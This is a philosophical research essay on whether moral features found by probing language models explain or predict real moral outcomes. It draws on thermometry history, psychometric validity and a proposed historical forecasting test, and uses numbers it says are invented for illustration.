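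| Workplace | Conditions | Injustice score | Chance of getting away | Runaways a year per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar estate beside a forest | Slavery, whipping, hunger | 9 | Good | 40 |
| Sugar estate on a small island with a garrison | Slavery, whipping, hunger | 9 | Poor | 4 |
| Tobacco farm beside a forest | Servants bound for five years, enough food | 5 | Good | 18 |
| Wheat farm beside a forest | Paid workers on one-year contracts | 2 | Good | 6 |

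The two sugar estates have the same score, but ten times as many people run away from the one beside the forest as from the one on the island. This does not count against the feature, because the people on the island have nowhere to go. Among the three workplaces beside a forest, more people run away where the score is higher.

Even if the same relationship held across all 300 regimes, it might come from opinions. People may have learned to call whipping and hunger unjust partly because they saw what workers would risk to escape them. This knowledge would then reach the feature through the network's training text and the probe's labels. The success would then show that the ordinary concept of injustice contains useful information about what people resist, a result that would interest sociologists as much as moral realists.

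### Violence, hunger and confinement

A critic can accept that the score predicts flight and still deny that injustice has anything to do with it. Workers ran away because their overseers beat, starved and confined them. In statistical terms, these facts screen off the moral score if the score adds nothing once the facts are known:

P(flight | facts, score) = P(flight | facts)

Suppose that the chance of getting away explains 20% of the variation between regimes in rates of flight. Adding the injustice score raises this to 40%. Adding violence, hunger and confinement instead raises it to 45%, and it stays at 45% when the score is added as well. In this case, the score adds no information about flight beyond those three facts.

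*Just No Damned Good* generalizes the objection. Anything with a moral property has it because of its other properties, so wherever a moral property seems to explain something, those other properties explain it equally well. Liggins (2016), in *Grounding, explanation, and multiple realization in mathematics and ethics*, gives the example of a revolt in a society with a discriminatory legal system. A realist may say the revolt happened because the society was unjust. But if the legal system made the society unjust, an anti-realist can say the revolt happened because of the legal system.

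The objection is even harder to avoid for a moral feature, because the network calculates the score from the description. Anyone who made perfect use of the description could learn nothing more from the score. If adding the score improved the forecast, say to 50%, this would show only that the critic's list was too short. Perhaps the list left out whether an owner sold children away from their parents. If the critic added that, the improvement might disappear.

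### When is a summary worth having?

A naturalist, who thinks that moral properties are part of the natural world, can reply that the same argument would rule out temperature. Sinclair describes a glass container that cracks because its contents are at 100°C. Someone who knew the motion of every molecule could explain the crack without mentioning temperature. But many other arrangements of molecules at 100°C would also have cracked the glass, and we could not learn this from a list of the actual motions. Temperature is real even though it depends entirely on the molecules.

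In a simpler example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a pigeon pecks at a crimson dot. The dot's being crimson was enough to make the pigeon peck, but that does not make its redness irrelevant. The philosopher David Brink argued similarly that racial oppression explains the protests in South Africa under apartheid better than any particular law does, since people would also have protested under slightly different laws. When Sinclair quotes this argument, he replaces "racial oppression" with "injustice", which makes the explanation more clearly moral but also easier to dispute. A historian could describe racial oppression as a fact about who held power over whom, without condemning it.

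The naturalist therefore needs the score to be a better summary than the alternatives, but doesn't need it to add information to a complete description. One way to test whether it is a better summary is to count each forecast's adjustable numbers and apply Akaike's formula from the discussion of overfitting. Suppose a forecast based on 12 non-moral facts and the chance of getting away has 14 adjustable numbers, while one based on the injustice score and the chance of getting away has three. The first fits the records better, with a log probability of −203 compared with −210.

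- Twelve facts: −203 − 14 = −217
- Injustice score: −210 − 3 = −213

The higher figure is better, so the formula favours the injustice score. It does not penalise the score for the network's billions of parameters, as long as training did not fit them to the runaway records. The score is simple to use, but if nobody can say what the feature responds to, it is a less satisfying explanation than temperature, which physicists can define.

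A stricter test is to apply both forecasts to a new kind of workplace without adjusting them. Suppose researchers fit them to plantations and then apply them to navy ships, where the men eat regularly but the navy pays them years late and keeps them aboard after promising to let them go. If different facts make different workplaces unjust, a formula based on whippings and rations should predict desertion poorly on ships, while the injustice score should still work. For example, the formula might explain only 25% of the variation in desertion and the score 38%. The critic could add late pay and broken promises to the formula, but would have to revise it again for debt bondage. If the score kept working without revision, that would be good evidence that it captures something these workplaces have in common.

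They may have misery in common rather than injustice. The researchers should therefore also score how unpleasant the work sounds, without reference to how people treat each other. They especially need this comparison because Liga and colleagues found that the parts of networks that most affect moral answers also respond to bad luck.

The two scores differ most on hardship that is fair and comfort that is unfair. Volunteers on a polar expedition may be colder and hungrier than servants in a rich household, but nobody has wronged them. In 1796 Ona Judge, an enslaved woman, escaped from George Washington's household, and she did not regret it even though she had to work harder afterwards. If misery were all that mattered, her escape would be surprising. If the injustice score predicted many such cases better than the misery score, the critic would need to add a desire for freedom to the list.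 Railton would welcome this, since he counts any interest that a society discounts, not just food and safety.

### Can an anti-realist use the same summary?

Liggins thinks anti-realists can have the benefits of a general explanation without accepting that injustice exists. They can say the revolt happened because the society had an "alleged realizer of injustice", meaning one of the features realists believe make a society unjust. This term covers discriminatory laws, unpaid labour and everything else realists have in mind, so it is just as general as "unjust". Liggins presents this as a challenge to realists, not a refutation. Realists now have to show that their own explanation is better, and they can't show this by pointing to an accurate score, because both sides would use the same score.

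Sinclair reaches a similar conclusion by considering how words work. If "injustice causes rebellions" is a useful explanation, that shows only that the word "injustice" is useful, not that it refers to a property. An expressivist could say that people disapprove of regimes that ignore the interests of those who work under them, and that such regimes provoke revolts. The feature would then be a good summary of what people disapprove of.

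Railton might reply that if a natural property explains revolts, and people respond to that same property when they use the word "unjust" carefully, there is no reason not to call it injustice. But identifying that property with injustice is partly a moral claim, and runaway records cannot establish it. Someone who thought that the interests of slaves did not matter could accept every figure in the example and still deny that slavery was unjust. Railton also acknowledges that broad historical patterns cannot decide between his standard and close rivals, such as one based on how benefits are distributed as well as their total.

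### Do people rebel because they believe they are wronged?

Harman's point about the youths and the cat suggests another objection, that people rebel because they believe someone has wronged them, whether or not anyone has. If so, a feature that predicts revolts may still only be predicting opinions, the workers' instead of the public's.

If injustice leads workers to believe that they are wronged, and that belief leads them to revolt, then injustice still helps to explain the revolt. Sinclair makes this point and adds that injustice may provoke violence even among people who have no concept of justice. Railton imagines a society that discounts the interests of some groups, although everyone in it believes it to be just. He expects morale and respect for authority to decline before anyone's beliefs change, and thinks this decline will help explain why people later come to believe that their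 society is unjust.

Dated records could test this prediction. In regimes with high scores, absences and careless work should increase before people petition against injustice. If the petitions usually came first, the belief would be the more likely cause.

A clearer test would separate injustice from the belief that something is unjust. Many coal owners in nineteenth-century Britain paid miners by the weight of coal they dug, and from 1860 the law allowed miners to appoint someone to check the weighing. In a hypothetical example, four mines have no such checker.

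| Mine | The owner's scales | What the miners believe | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Record 10% too little | The scales are honest | 10% low |
| B | Honest | The owner is cheating them | Normal |
| C | Honest, but there is 10% less coal to dig | The scales are honest | 10% low |
| D | Honest | The scales are honest | Normal |

If only beliefs matter, the miners at B will strike and there will be no unrest at the other three mines. If more miners leave A than D, something other than belief is affecting them, but it may just be the low pay. The important comparison is between A and C, where pay and beliefs are the same and only A's owner is cheating. If equal numbers leave both, the hidden injustice has no effect beyond the money it costs the miners. If more leave A, it may be because they can see they are digging as much coal as before for less money, even though they do not know why.

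A feature computed from a full description of each mine would presumably score A high and B low. It would then mispredict where the next strike will happen but correctly identify which miners the owner has wronged. A feature that scored B higher might forecast strikes better, but only because it tracked what the miners believed.

Some outcomes do not depend on anyone's moral beliefs. A baby born on a sugar estate has no views about slavery, so if injustice scores predicted how many babies died, the babies' beliefs could not be the explanation. But infant deaths also depend very directly on food, disease and how soon mothers have to return to the fields. These facts can screen off a moral score, meaning that once they are known, the score no longer improves the prediction. Revolts are harder to explain by hunger and violence alone, partly because they often depend on what people think they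 are owed. So the outcomes that best avoid the objection about belief tend to be the ones for which a moral score is most easily screened off.

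## How can success be checked without knowing the moral truth?

Eighteenth-century thermometer makers had to decide which thermometers to trust before anyone knew the true temperature. Two thermometers can agree at the freezing and boiling points of water and disagree everywhere in between. *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of the same name, gives an example in which a mercury thermometer reads 50°C, an alcohol thermometer reads 44°C and a water thermometer reads 26°C. To find out which liquid expands evenly as it gets hotter, we would already need to know the temperature.

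In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to get round this problem by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts at 0°C and 100°C ought to give 50°C, so he calculated the temperature of each mixture and compared it with the readings of different thermometers. The mercury thermometer came closest. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat, and nobody could check this without a reliable thermometer. John Dalton later argued that the mixtures were really hotter than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy argued that they were colder.

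### Regnault's test

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault used a test that needed much weaker assumptions:

1. Choose a type of thermometer, such as mercury in glass.
2. Make several that differ in some way that should not matter, such as the kind of glass.
3. Expose them to the same heat and compare the readings.
4. If they disagree, reject the type.

Mercury thermometers failed because their readings depended on the type of glass. When an air thermometer gave 350°C, mercury in ordinary glass gave 354°C and mercury in crystal gave 360.5°C. Two air thermometers filled with air of different densities stayed within 0.3°C of each other up to 340°C, so Regnault used air thermometers for high temperatures.

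The test relies on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property cannot have two values in the same situation. If two thermometers give different readings for the same heat, at least one must be wrong. But two that agree may both be wrong, so Regnault had not proved that air thermometers were accurate. NYU's notes add that the test might not have picked out one type, since several types could each have been consistent but disagreed with one another.

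Scientists therefore also compared instruments that worked in different ways. In *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo describes how Claude Pouillet estimated the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which measures temperature electrically. All gave about −40°C. None had a secure basis, but it would have been a strange coincidence if they had all been wrong by the same amount.

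Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Scientists start with an imperfect standard, develop a better one from it, and then use the better one to correct the first. People originally trusted thermometers because they roughly agreed with the sense of touch. Now, if a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one and a thermometer gives the same reading for both, we trust the thermometer over our sense of touch.

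### Where the comparison breaks down

A moral feature might develop in the same way. Researchers fit it to human judgments, and it might eventually become good enough to correct some of those judgments. But thermometry had several advantages that research on moral features lacks.

Thermometer makers had fixed points, but it took a lot of work to find stable ones because water doesn't always boil at the same temperature. After De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, it reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Scientists eventually got a stable fixed point by using steam at standard pressure. The closest equivalent in ethics is a judgment that everyone feels sure about, such as that torturing a child for fun is wrong. Unlike the temperature of steam, though, this kind of fixed point rests only on people's agreement, and many people in 1700 would have been just as sure that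 wives must obey their husbands.

The principle of single value is also less secure in ethics. Some dilemmas may have no single right answer, and if relativism is true, the right answer can vary between cultures. Two features could then give different answers without either being wrong.

Physicists eventually explained why thermometers work. Molecules move faster in a hotter liquid, which usually makes the liquid expand. Nobody has a comparable account of how the wrongness of an act could affect a neural network, except through what people have written about such acts.

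Researchers do not agree on what to measure. In 1693 Edmond Halley complained that each thermometer maker used his own standard (quoted in NYU's notes). Similarly, MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that each test of language models today defines moral competence differently and so reaches different conclusions.

### Does the wording change the score?

The closest equivalent of Regnault's test is to describe the same act in several ways and see whether the feature's score changes. If "he took her bicycle without asking" scores 7 out of 10 for wrongness and "her bicycle was taken by him without permission" scores 3, at least one score is wrong, and we can tell without knowing how bad it is to take a bicycle. The test has already exposed some weak features, including those that responded mainly to the word "morally".

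A feature can pass this test and still encode a prejudice. If it gives a high score to anything a foreigner does, it will do so however the act is worded. Averaging over many wordings removes random errors but not the prejudice.

It can also be hard to say which changes should not affect the score. Hardly anyone thinks it matters whether a sentence is active or passive. But requiring the same score when a stranger is replaced with the agent's own child would mean taking a side on whether favouring relatives is a bias.

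Consistency tests are still less common than accuracy tests. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the opinions of paid volunteers, and 28 checked whether the verdicts were consistent.

### Agreement between independent features

Pouillet's comparison suggests fitting several moral features to different material and checking whether they agree. Agreement would show that a result does not depend on the quirks of one network or one group of labellers. How much more it would show depends on whether the features could share mistakes.

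Suppose 100 yes-or-no cases each have a right answer, and two features get 80 right each. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on about 64 cases and both wrong on about 4, so they will agree on about 68 cases and be right on about 94% of those. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they will agree on all 100 but be right on only 80%. More agreement can therefore be weaker evidence that the shared answers are right, and researchers cannot easily tell whether the features share mistakes without knowing the right answers.

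Psychologists have long dealt with this problem. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) distinguishes reliability, or agreement between very similar methods, from validity, which requires agreement between very different ones. It cites a study in which schoolchildren rated one another. Their ratings for courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings for honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The courtesy ratings seem to have depended more on the method than on courtesy, perhaps because children rated popular classmates higher on both traits.

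By this standard, agreement between two probes in the same network is mostly a sign of reliability. Agreement would be more impressive between features from a network trained only on medieval Chinese texts and features from another trained only on medieval Latin texts, as long as different people had written the labels for each. Even these features could share a bias, because the writers all had similar human emotions and lived in societies that needed some rules against theft and murder to survive.

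Even in physics, philosophers disagree about how much we can conclude from agreement between measurements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that measurements may agree because they share a bias. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2018) argues that successful measurements tell us something true but limited about the world. A moral realist who relies on agreement between features needs at least this limited conclusion to hold in ethics, where truly independent instruments are much harder to find.

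### What should a moral concept go with?

Psychologists also have to check tests of things that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to check a test when there is no accepted standard to compare it with. An anxiety test should correlate with the things that a theory links to anxiety, and not with things the theory doesn't link to it. When a test meets both conditions, psychologists say it has construct validity.

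In Cronbach and Meehl's example, students' scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety, or it might measure how much the students care about their studies. Further studies find that the scores correlate 0.45 with how tense the students' friends think they are, and 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair the students' thinking. The scores are almost unrelated to the students' career aims or social class. Caring about their studies would not explain this pattern, so anxiety is the better interpretation.

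Low correlations with measures of other traits matter as much as high correlations with measures of the same trait. Campbell and Fiske describe a test of social intelligence whose parts correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.29 to 0.48 with the parts of a test of general mental alertness, so there was little reason to think that it measured a separate social ability. Some moral features have a similar problem, since the models in which Cho and colleagues found them also mixed up morality with grammar and price. The evidence for whole networks is more encouraging. *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2026) found that scores on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict how well models reasoned about moral problems, which suggests that its test measures more than general ability.

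A correlation can also be suspiciously high. Cronbach and Meehl expect children to find the questions on an intelligence test easier as they get older, but they would distrust a question whose results had a correlation of 0.95 with age, because it would measure little besides age. Similarly, a moral feature that matched public opinion almost perfectly would measure public opinion very well, but we could not use it to find where the public is wrong.

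Cronbach and Meehl also describe how people can come to trust a test over the standard they first used to judge it. Psychologists originally valued Alfred Binet's intelligence test because its results agreed with teachers' opinions. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers called him stupid, psychologists would look for what was misleading the teachers. People could come to trust a moral feature in the same way if it was linked to enough other things, including some that are not opinions, such as how often enslaved people fled plantations.

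It is hard to decide which links a moral concept ought to have. A utilitarian would want the scores to depend on happiness alone, while a follower of Kant would take that as a sign that the feature ignores rights and promises. Cronbach and Meehl expected similar disagreements in psychology, where one psychologist might use "aggressiveness" to mean open attacks and another might include hidden hostility. The same evidence could then convince one that a test works and the other that it does not. Cronbach and Meehl conclude that a test can be validated publicly only among people who accept roughly the same theory. People do not share a theory of morality to that degree.

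### When people change their minds

The most interesting result would be if the feature's classifications differed from most people's current moral judgments, but those people came to agree with them after learning more and thinking it over. A feature that only copied current opinion could not produce this result.

Suppose researchers choose 40 practices, each accepted by about 75% of people. The feature gives 20 of them high scores for wrongness and the other 20 low scores. The researchers publish the scores, then invite a random sample of people to spend several weekends learning the facts, hearing arguments from both sides and questioning the speakers. The figures below are invented.

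| Practices | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 that the feature scored as wrong | 75% | 45% |
| 20 that the feature scored as permissible | 75% | 70% |

The researchers need the second group of practices because discussion might just make people less certain. That would pull any large majority towards 50%, and a feature that always opposed the majority would appear to have predicted the change. In this case, acceptance fell by 30 points for the first group and only 5 for the second, so growing doubt does not explain most of the first group's fall. The researchers would also question people who had not attended the discussions, in case opinion was changing anyway.

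This is stronger evidence than an ordinary forecast of moral change. Wealth, fashion or propaganda can move public opinion over several decades, but here the researchers know what people heard. They still have to find out why people changed their minds.

People may come to agree with the network only because they learned a fact. Suppose most people think that lobsters feel no pain, but the network's training text includes evidence that they do. The feature may then give boiling lobsters alive a high score just because the usual objection to cruelty applies. Participants who hear the same evidence will reach the same verdict. The network would then have had better information about lobsters than the participants, but not a better moral concept. To detect this, the researchers could give some participants only the facts and see whether they change their views as much as those who also hear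 the moral arguments.

The choice of arguments also matters. Jansson and Strimling found that arguments from authority, loyalty and purity moved conservatives but not liberals, so organisers could influence the result by leaving them out. It would be fairer to let each side choose its own arguments, and to recruit people with very different political views. If liberals came to accept the predicted view but conservatives did not, the feature might only have predicted what liberals think after a long discussion.

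Some people may be won over by a bad argument. Cronbach and Meehl cite the psychologist Harold Gulliksen, who argued that if coaching raises pupils' scores on an intelligence test and they also do better at school, the test is probably measuring something real, but if only their scores go up, it is a poor test. Similarly, people who have thought about a practice, rather than been coached to change their answer to one question, should be able to explain the other side's case, apply their new opinion to similar practices and still hold it six months later.

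Researchers could also test the discussions by giving another group a polished argument with a hidden mistake. If the bad argument changed people's views just as much, the discussions would be a poor way to separate good arguments from bad ones, and agreement with the feature would be weak evidence of success.

Even excellent discussions start from the opinions people already have. In *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, Koon (2021) discusses arguments by Sharon Street and Richard Joyce that if moral realism is true, the evolutionary origins of our moral beliefs leave them systematically unjustified. If they are right, reflection might make the beliefs more consistent without bringing them closer to the truth. Replacing the public with philosophers may not help. In *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, Rini explains that psychologists have found that irrelevant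 factors distort ordinary people's moral intuitions, and that philosophers disagree about whether training makes their own more reliable.

### When the network does the persuading

If the participants discuss the practices with a chatbot that runs on the network containing the feature, the feature will influence the chatbot's answers. The chatbot may then make a better case for the feature's verdict than for the alternative. If the participants come to agree with that verdict, their agreement may show only that the chatbot is persuasive. This is a serious possibility, because GPT-4 could already predict fairly well which messages would change people's answers in experiments.

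The simplest precaution is to keep the network out of the discussions. People who have not seen the feature's scores should choose the speakers and write the material, without help from a language model. The participants should not see the scores either, since some might accept a verdict just because it came from an AI system, without thinking the question through. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* notes that relying on experts is normal in many subjects but seems suspicious in ethics.

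The researchers could also measure how much influence the chatbot would have had. They could add one group in which it argues for the feature's verdicts and another in which it argues equally hard against them. The table gives invented results for the 20 practices that the feature scored as wrong.

| Who made the arguments | Accepted after |
|---|---|
| People who had not seen the scores | 45% |
| Chatbot, for the feature's verdicts | 30% |
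| Chatbot, against the feature's verdicts | 70% |

The chatbot can move opinion a long way in either direction, so a reversal in a discussion it led would be weak evidence. The 45% figure is much better evidence because the chatbot had no part in that group.

The network may still have influenced the participants before the study began, if they use chatbots at home. The researchers could compare people who often ask chatbots for advice with people who never do. If both groups come to agree with the network to the same extent, the chatbots are probably not responsible. Using a network that the public has never had access to would also help, although a popular chatbot trained on much the same text might give similar moral advice.

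### Can anyone mark a moral test?

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that it is impossible to build a benchmark for how ethical an AI system is. A benchmark needs test cases and a way to score the answers, so somebody has to know which answers are right. The Moral Machine, an online game in which people choose whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable crash, provides a data set that could serve as a benchmark. A network that matches the players' choices has shown that it can predict them, but this doesn't tell us what the car ought to do.

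LaCroix and Luccioni also point out that philosophers design moral dilemmas to bring out conflicts between theories, not to have a correct answer. They argue that researchers are not entitled to assume moral realism is true, and that if it is false, there are no moral facts to compare a network's answers with. Even if it is true, a network used in the real world will encounter rare situations missing from its training data, and mistakes in those could be very harmful. LaCroix and Luccioni would prefer researchers to ask which values a system has and whose they are.

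Their objection works well against any test that treats the majority's answer as correct. But some things can be tested without an answer key. Regnault had good reason to reject mercury thermometers at high temperatures, even though he had no list of true temperatures. A moral feature can likewise fail if its score changes with the wording or with price.

LaCroix and Luccioni could correctly answer that Regnault was measuring something real, while a feature might pass every check even if there were no moral facts. The checks are better at exposing bad features than at showing that a good one measures moral truth, so researchers should not add up the results and call the total an ethics score.

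Snoswell and colleagues agree that moral ground truth is unavailable except in extreme cases, but they think we can still judge a network much as we judge one another. We expect other people to avoid outrageous opinions, give adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike and make understandable mistakes, even though we don't expect them to be right about every moral question. This standard is sensible for a chatbot that gives advice, but it suits the search for new moral knowledge less well, because somebody has to decide which opinions are outrageous. Most citizens of ancient Athens might have considered the abolition of slavery outrageous, so the standard could have penalised a feature for what now looks like its greatest success.

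Railton makes a broader reply in Future of Life Institute's *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020). He agrees that ethics is more than opinion sampling, because we use it to criticise opinions, including our own. He argues that we cannot prove from scratch that we have moral knowledge, but that the same is true of knowledge about the physical world, since any proof would rely on something we already know. In science we start with methods of criticism that seem to work and try to improve them, and Railton thinks we should do the same in ethics. He adds that constructivists and pragmatists could accept this as readily as realists. His reply gives us a reason to take people's considered opinions seriously, but it will not persuade someone who doubts that people have ever discovered anything through moral criticism.

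### What would a reversal mean?

If the experiment with the 40 practices succeeds and nobody can find a fault in it, everyone should agree that the feature predicted what people would think of the practices after learning more and discussing them. Whether the feature also tracked moral truth depends on what moral truth is.

| View of morality | What people's acceptance after reflection is | What the feature got right |
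|---|---|---|
| Constructivism | Close to what makes a moral claim true | Probably some moral truths |
| Robust realism | Fallible evidence of moral truth | Perhaps some moral truths |
| Relativism | A clearer view of one group's standards, or a change in them | What is wrong by that group's standards |
| Expressivism | A considered attitude | Which attitudes people would come to have |
| Error theory | A better-informed mistake | Which false beliefs people would come to have |

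The result is most impressive on a constructivist view, because the experiment then comes close to observing moral truth directly. The test is still imperfect, because a few weekends of discussion may be far from the conditions constructivists have in mind, which might require people to have equal power or unlimited time.

Robust realists think that even well-informed people can be wrong, so for them the result is only as good as people's ability to recognise the truth. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a practice is wrong. If people who have thought about it condemn 70% of wrong practices and 30% of permissible ones, then their condemnation raises that chance to

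(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.70

If they condemn 50% of each, the chance stays at 50%. The realist has to argue that the real figures are closer to the first pair, because measuring them would require a list of which practices are really wrong.

Realists who think wrongness has no effects face a further problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test measures something only if the thing exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. On that definition, a feature could give the right verdict every time and still not measure wrongness.

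Error theorists and expressivists think there is nothing further to track, but they can still find the result useful if, for example, they prefer to act on well-informed attitudes rather than hasty ones. An expressivist who comes to disapprove of the practices may say that the feature was right about them. On the expressivist view, this statement expresses agreement with the feature's verdict rather than reporting a discovery.

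These views also differ about what a failed prediction would mean. Suppose people discuss a practice for months and still accept it, although the feature gave it a high score for wrongness. A constructivist who thinks the discussion was good enough has to conclude that the score was inaccurate. A robust realist can say that the score was accurate and the people were wrong, but would need some independent evidence that their thinking was flawed, just as someone claiming moral regress would.

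## What would a convincing test look like?

Nobody appears to have fixed a moral feature in advance and then scored its forecasts against fair rivals. In the illustrative test described here, researchers take a model whose training text ends in 1930, find a moral feature in it, and use it to forecast how American opinion of 60 practices changed between about 1940 and 1980. The results are invented, but the surveys, models and earlier studies the test draws on are real.

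### A feature made from the period's own judgments

The end of 1930 is a convenient cutoff. As Underwood and colleagues note, usable English text is most plentiful for the decades just before it, and national opinion polls began a few years after it. The researchers use the base version of the vintage model talkie. They also train smaller models with other cutoffs, to check that the results don't depend on one network. Training these need not take much compute. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained three models of classical Chinese that differed only in their training text, each in about four hours on one graphics processor.

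The probe's labels have to come from the same period, or the probe will learn modern verdicts. The researchers collect 2,000 passages from sermons, advice columns, novels and court judgments in which a writer before 1931 clearly condemns or accepts an act. Assistants record the writer's verdict, not their own, and delete the words that express it. None of the passages concerns any of the 60 practices on the test list.

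An old survey provides a check on the result. Brogan's *A Study in Statistical Ethics* reports how 534 students at the University of Texas ranked 16 practices from worst to least bad between 1919 and 1921. Students had drawn up the list themselves, and it includes stealing, gossip, dancing, smoking and Sabbath breaking. The men's and women's rankings correlated at 0.98, so if the feature ranks the practices very differently, survey noise would not explain the difference. The researchers use these rankings to choose a layer of the network.

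After that, the researchers change nothing. They publish the feature and its ranking of the 60 practices before anyone compares the ranking with later surveys. They still know what happened in the twentieth century, so a second team that has not seen the scores collects the outcomes. Using a current model to forecast surveys in 2040 would remove hindsight altogether, but the results would take 14 years to arrive.

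### From a score to a forecast

A feature that only reproduced the opinions of 1930 would forecast no change. A learned feature can forecast change only where people judged one practice inconsistently with how they judged others. If they condemned a practice much less than other acts with the same score, the forecast is that condemnation of it will grow.

gap = condemnation expected from the feature's score − condemnation in an early survey

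| Practice | Condemned in about 1940 | Expected from the score | Forecast for 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wife takes a job although her husband can support her | 75% | 40% | Less condemnation |
| A teacher beats a pupil | 20% | 50% | More condemnation |
| A man plays cards for money | 45% | 47% | Slightly more condemnation |

The researchers should calculate the gap from one early survey and measure later change from a different one, because an error in a shared survey could make a forecast look correct. Suppose an unrepresentative sample makes card-playing look 10 points less condemned than it was. The gap is then 10 points too large. If opinion stays the same, the next accurate survey will still show condemnation rising by 10 points, as if the forecast had come true.

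Even then, a useless feature could do better than a coin flip. If its scores mean nothing, the predictions based on it will be roughly average condemnation for everything, which implies that every extreme opinion will become more moderate. Over 40 years, many do. To measure how much accuracy this effect alone can produce, the researchers fit another feature to the same passages with the verdicts shuffled at random. The moral feature has to be more accurate than the shuffled one, not just more than 50% accurate.

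### Choosing the practices

Yakura and colleagues have already looked for suitable questions. They kept 12 of about 420 wordings from the General Social Survey and Gallup polls first held between 1936 and 1969. Each had to make sense to a reader before 1930, ask for a moral evaluation rather than a fact, contain no openly moral words, and still be relevant today. They also turned questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman taking a paying job. This format suits a base model, which can only continue text.

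Requiring questions to still be relevant made sense for an experiment on living people, but it would spoil a forecasting test by removing controversies that died out, which a forecaster should also have to handle. A list from the 1920s would avoid this hindsight. Brogan's students named more than a hundred other practices, each mentioned by fewer than ten students, but pollsters never asked the public about most of these.

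A reasonable compromise is to include every moral question that a national poll asked before 1945 and again after 1970. Someone who has seen the wordings but not the answers should select the questions and report how many were excluded because no poll repeated them. Hindsight would still have some influence on the selection, since pollsters tend to repeat questions that are still in dispute.

Few surveys from before 1930 were repeated later. Web del Sol's *Things Regarded as Wrong* summarises one from 1923 that researchers repeated in 1953. In both years, children marked more things as wrong than adolescents, and adolescents marked more than young adults. Comparing students in 1920 with adults in 1970 would therefore mix the effects of age and moral change, so the second team has to match the ages.

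### The forecasts to beat

The simplest rival prediction is that nothing will change. This prediction has no direction, so the researchers can compare it with the feature's predictions only by the size of the errors. To do this, they need to know how much of a gap usually closes in 40 years, which they estimate from 20 practices that are not on the list.

A second rival extends the existing trend. There are almost no polls from before 1936 to extend, but old text can stand in for them. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) estimated the moral tone of words in each decade from 1800 to 1999 by comparing their use with that of known words for virtues and vices. "Slavery" started on the border between virtue and vice and moved towards vice, with a drop around the 1860s. The researchers running the test could use text up to 1930 to extend such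 trends, though they would need lists of virtues and vices from the period, because Xie and colleagues used a modern dictionary. They would also have to watch for words that changed meaning, as "gay" did.

Argument advantage should be a stronger rival. Strimling and colleagues point out that it can forecast even issues with no past polls. But today's raters know that working wives became respectable, and this may affect which arguments they think of. The researchers can instead take arguments from newspapers and speeches before 1931 and remove any mention of the practice, so that raters see only "it is unfair to forbid her this". The raters decide whether each argument appeals to harm, fairness, liberty or something else, and someone else tallies the results for each side.

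The last rival forecast is that opinion will move the way most reformers wanted. Reformers of the period disagreed with majority opinion on many subjects. *Moral Valuations About Men and Women*, a sequel to Brogan's study, reports that feminists, for instance, had condemned judging women more harshly than men for the same conduct. To make the forecast, the researchers draw a random sample of reform newspapers and pamphlets, including those for prohibition and eugenics, and record how often they take each side. If the feature does no better than this forecast, it may have learned only which causes the reformers supported.

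### Etiquette, fashion and pleasantness

A feature could beat all these rivals without being specifically moral, because any pattern of approval and disapproval in old text might contain hints about the future. To test this, the researchers fit control features for etiquette, fashion and pleasantness, using 2,000 passages and the same procedure for each, and use them to forecast the same 60 moral changes. They avoid the chat version of talkie because Levine and colleagues trained it on etiquette manuals, which could give the etiquette feature an unfair advantage.

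The pleasantness control is important because moral words also tend to be pleasant or unpleasant. Xie and colleagues' moral scores for about 12,000 words correlated at 0.43 with people's ratings of how pleasant the words were.

| Forecast | Directions right, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Moral feature | 48 |
| Argument advantage | 41 |
| What reformers wanted | 39 |
| Etiquette feature | 37 |
| Trend in old text | 36 |
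| Pleasantness feature | 35 |
| Feature with shuffled verdicts | 34 |
| Fashion feature | 31 |

If the etiquette feature had also got 48 right, the moral feature's success would not have been specific to morality. A further check is to use both features to forecast 60 changes in manners, such as whether men raise their hats to women. Suppose the moral feature gets 33 of these right and the etiquette feature gets 46. Each feature then does best on its own subject, which is hard to explain if both respond to approval in general.

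Morality and etiquette overlap, so the test should not require the control to fail completely. Brogan's students put swearing and snobbishness on the same list as stealing. *The Relation of Motion Pictures to Standards of Morality*, a study of films, goes further and describes morality as "merely conformity with the mores of the group". If that is right, a feature for custom in general should forecast moral change as well as the moral feature does.

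The test also needs a control for later text leaking into the training data. Liu found at least four books from after 1840 in a collection that should have ended there. They made up about 0.05% of the text, and none of Liu's tests on the finished model revealed such contamination. The researchers could train a copy of one of their small models with the same proportion of 1970s text added to its training data. If the copy forecasts much better than the original, a leak of that size could explain the feature's success.

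### Does the network need the feature?

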